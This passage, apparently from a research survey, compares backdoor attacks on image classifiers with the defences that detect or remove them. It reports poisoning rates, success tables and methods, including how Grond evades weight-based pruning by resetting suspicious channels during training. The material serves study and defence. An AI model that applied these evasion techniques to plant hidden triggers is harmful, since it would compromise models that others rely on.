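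Adap-Blend's success rate is 12.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary blending. The extra images with correct labels account for much of both the stealth and this loss. SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poisoned images when there were no such extra images and none when there were 200, but the success rate fell to 74.1% with the 200 added. Without the varied and fainter training triggers, the success rate was only 52.1%.

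Adap-Patch loses little attack success in this test, but its test images are easier to notice. Tajalli and colleagues found that its two opaque patches cause nearly six times the squared error of the BadNets patch.

Both attacks also need the right number of poisoned images. Qi and colleagues found that the separation returns as the number approaches 1,000. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, raising the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5% cut Adap-Patch's success from 92.2% to 30.1%, perhaps because the network then trains on enough correctly labelled images with patches to learn to ignore the patches. On the other three datasets, Adap-Patch succeeded less than 3% of the time at the 0.3% rate.

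### Grond and the network's weights

A defender who receives a finished model has no training images to sort, but can look for channels that carry the backdoor. Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly channel $k$ reacts to the trigger, averaged over a set of clean images $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|f_k(x)-f_k(T(x))\big\|_2$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the channel's output. The formula contains $T$, which a defender does not know. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it from clean images. For each class, they compute the smallest single shift in the last hidden layer that would move all the images into that class. A class with an unusually small shift is the likely target, and they retrain the network to resist that shift.

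A defender can also use the network's weights, without the trigger or any images, to calculate an upper bound on how much each channel amplifies changes in its input. Channels with unusually high bounds are candidates for pruning.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 existing attacks against such defences and then built Grond to withstand them. (They are not the team behind *BATT*.) Grond's trigger is a faint pattern that pushes images towards the target class, much like the one in Narcissus, and changes no pixel by more than 8 levels on CIFAR-10. The attacker adds it to correctly labelled images of that class. After every pass through the training data, the attacker calculates each channel's bound $\sigma_k$ and replaces the weights of any channel for which

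$$\sigma_k > \text{mean}(\sigma) + u\cdot\text{std}(\sigma)$$

with the average weights of its layer, where $u$ is a fixed threshold. Over many passes, this spreads the backdoor over many channels. Setting the weights to zero instead prevented training from converging.

The table shows average success rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, before and after four defences that prune the network and five that retrain it.

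| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

Averages across defenses overstate how well the attacks survive, because a defender would choose the best method. After FT-SAM, a form of retraining that corrects unusually large weights, the attack success rate was 1.7% for the blended pattern, 24.0% for Narcissus and 80.1% for Grond. Grond's result depends on its channel replacement step. In a test on another architecture, its success rate after FT-SAM was 92.0% with that step and 2.4% without it.

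Grond requires the attacker to control training, and its trigger causes almost ten times as much squared error as BppAttack's on CIFAR-10. Grond is also less reliable when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, Tajalli and colleagues measured 76.6% success on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on Imagenette.

Grond may also lower the bound too far. The benchmark treats a bound of 0 as ideal, but a clean ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a largest bound of 6.1, while the two Grond networks had 3.6 and 3.2. If a footprint is a difference from a clean network, this gap is one. A defender who trains a few clean networks for comparison might notice that Grond's channels are suspiciously even.

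### From "people cannot see it" to "it is hard to detect"

BppAttack is the best test of this inference because people did no better than guessing when they tried to spot its triggers. In the benchmark, its poisoned CIFAR-10 images formed a group in feature space with a silhouette score of 0.50, almost as distinct as the group with the BadNets patch, which scored 0.51. Pruning and retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor. People also missed ISSBA's hidden strings and the single grey pixel, but the detectors that examined features caught both.

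Narcissus, by contrast, has the largest image footprint of the ten attacks, but it survived pruning better than any of the older triggers in the table above. A trigger's visibility to people is therefore a poor guide to what a defender can find inside the network.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a faint trigger needs stronger internal features to take effect, which would explain why WaNet and BppAttack were so easy to remove. The benchmark only partly supports this idea. Both attacks have larger parameter footprints than the blended pattern, but the plainly visible BadNets patch has a footprint the same size as theirs. Easy removal also doesn't show that invisible triggers are easier to detect, because a defender can prune a network without learning whether it had a backdoor.

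Tajalli and colleagues ran ten defences on two of their datasets and adjusted the results for each attack's original success rate. A small footprint in one space tended to help an attack evade defences that examine that space, but no measure predicted evasion of all ten. How hard a trigger is to detect therefore depends on what the defender has access to. BppAttack is hard for a moderator to see in uploaded pictures, but someone with the training set can sort its images by their features, and someone with only the finished model can prune it.
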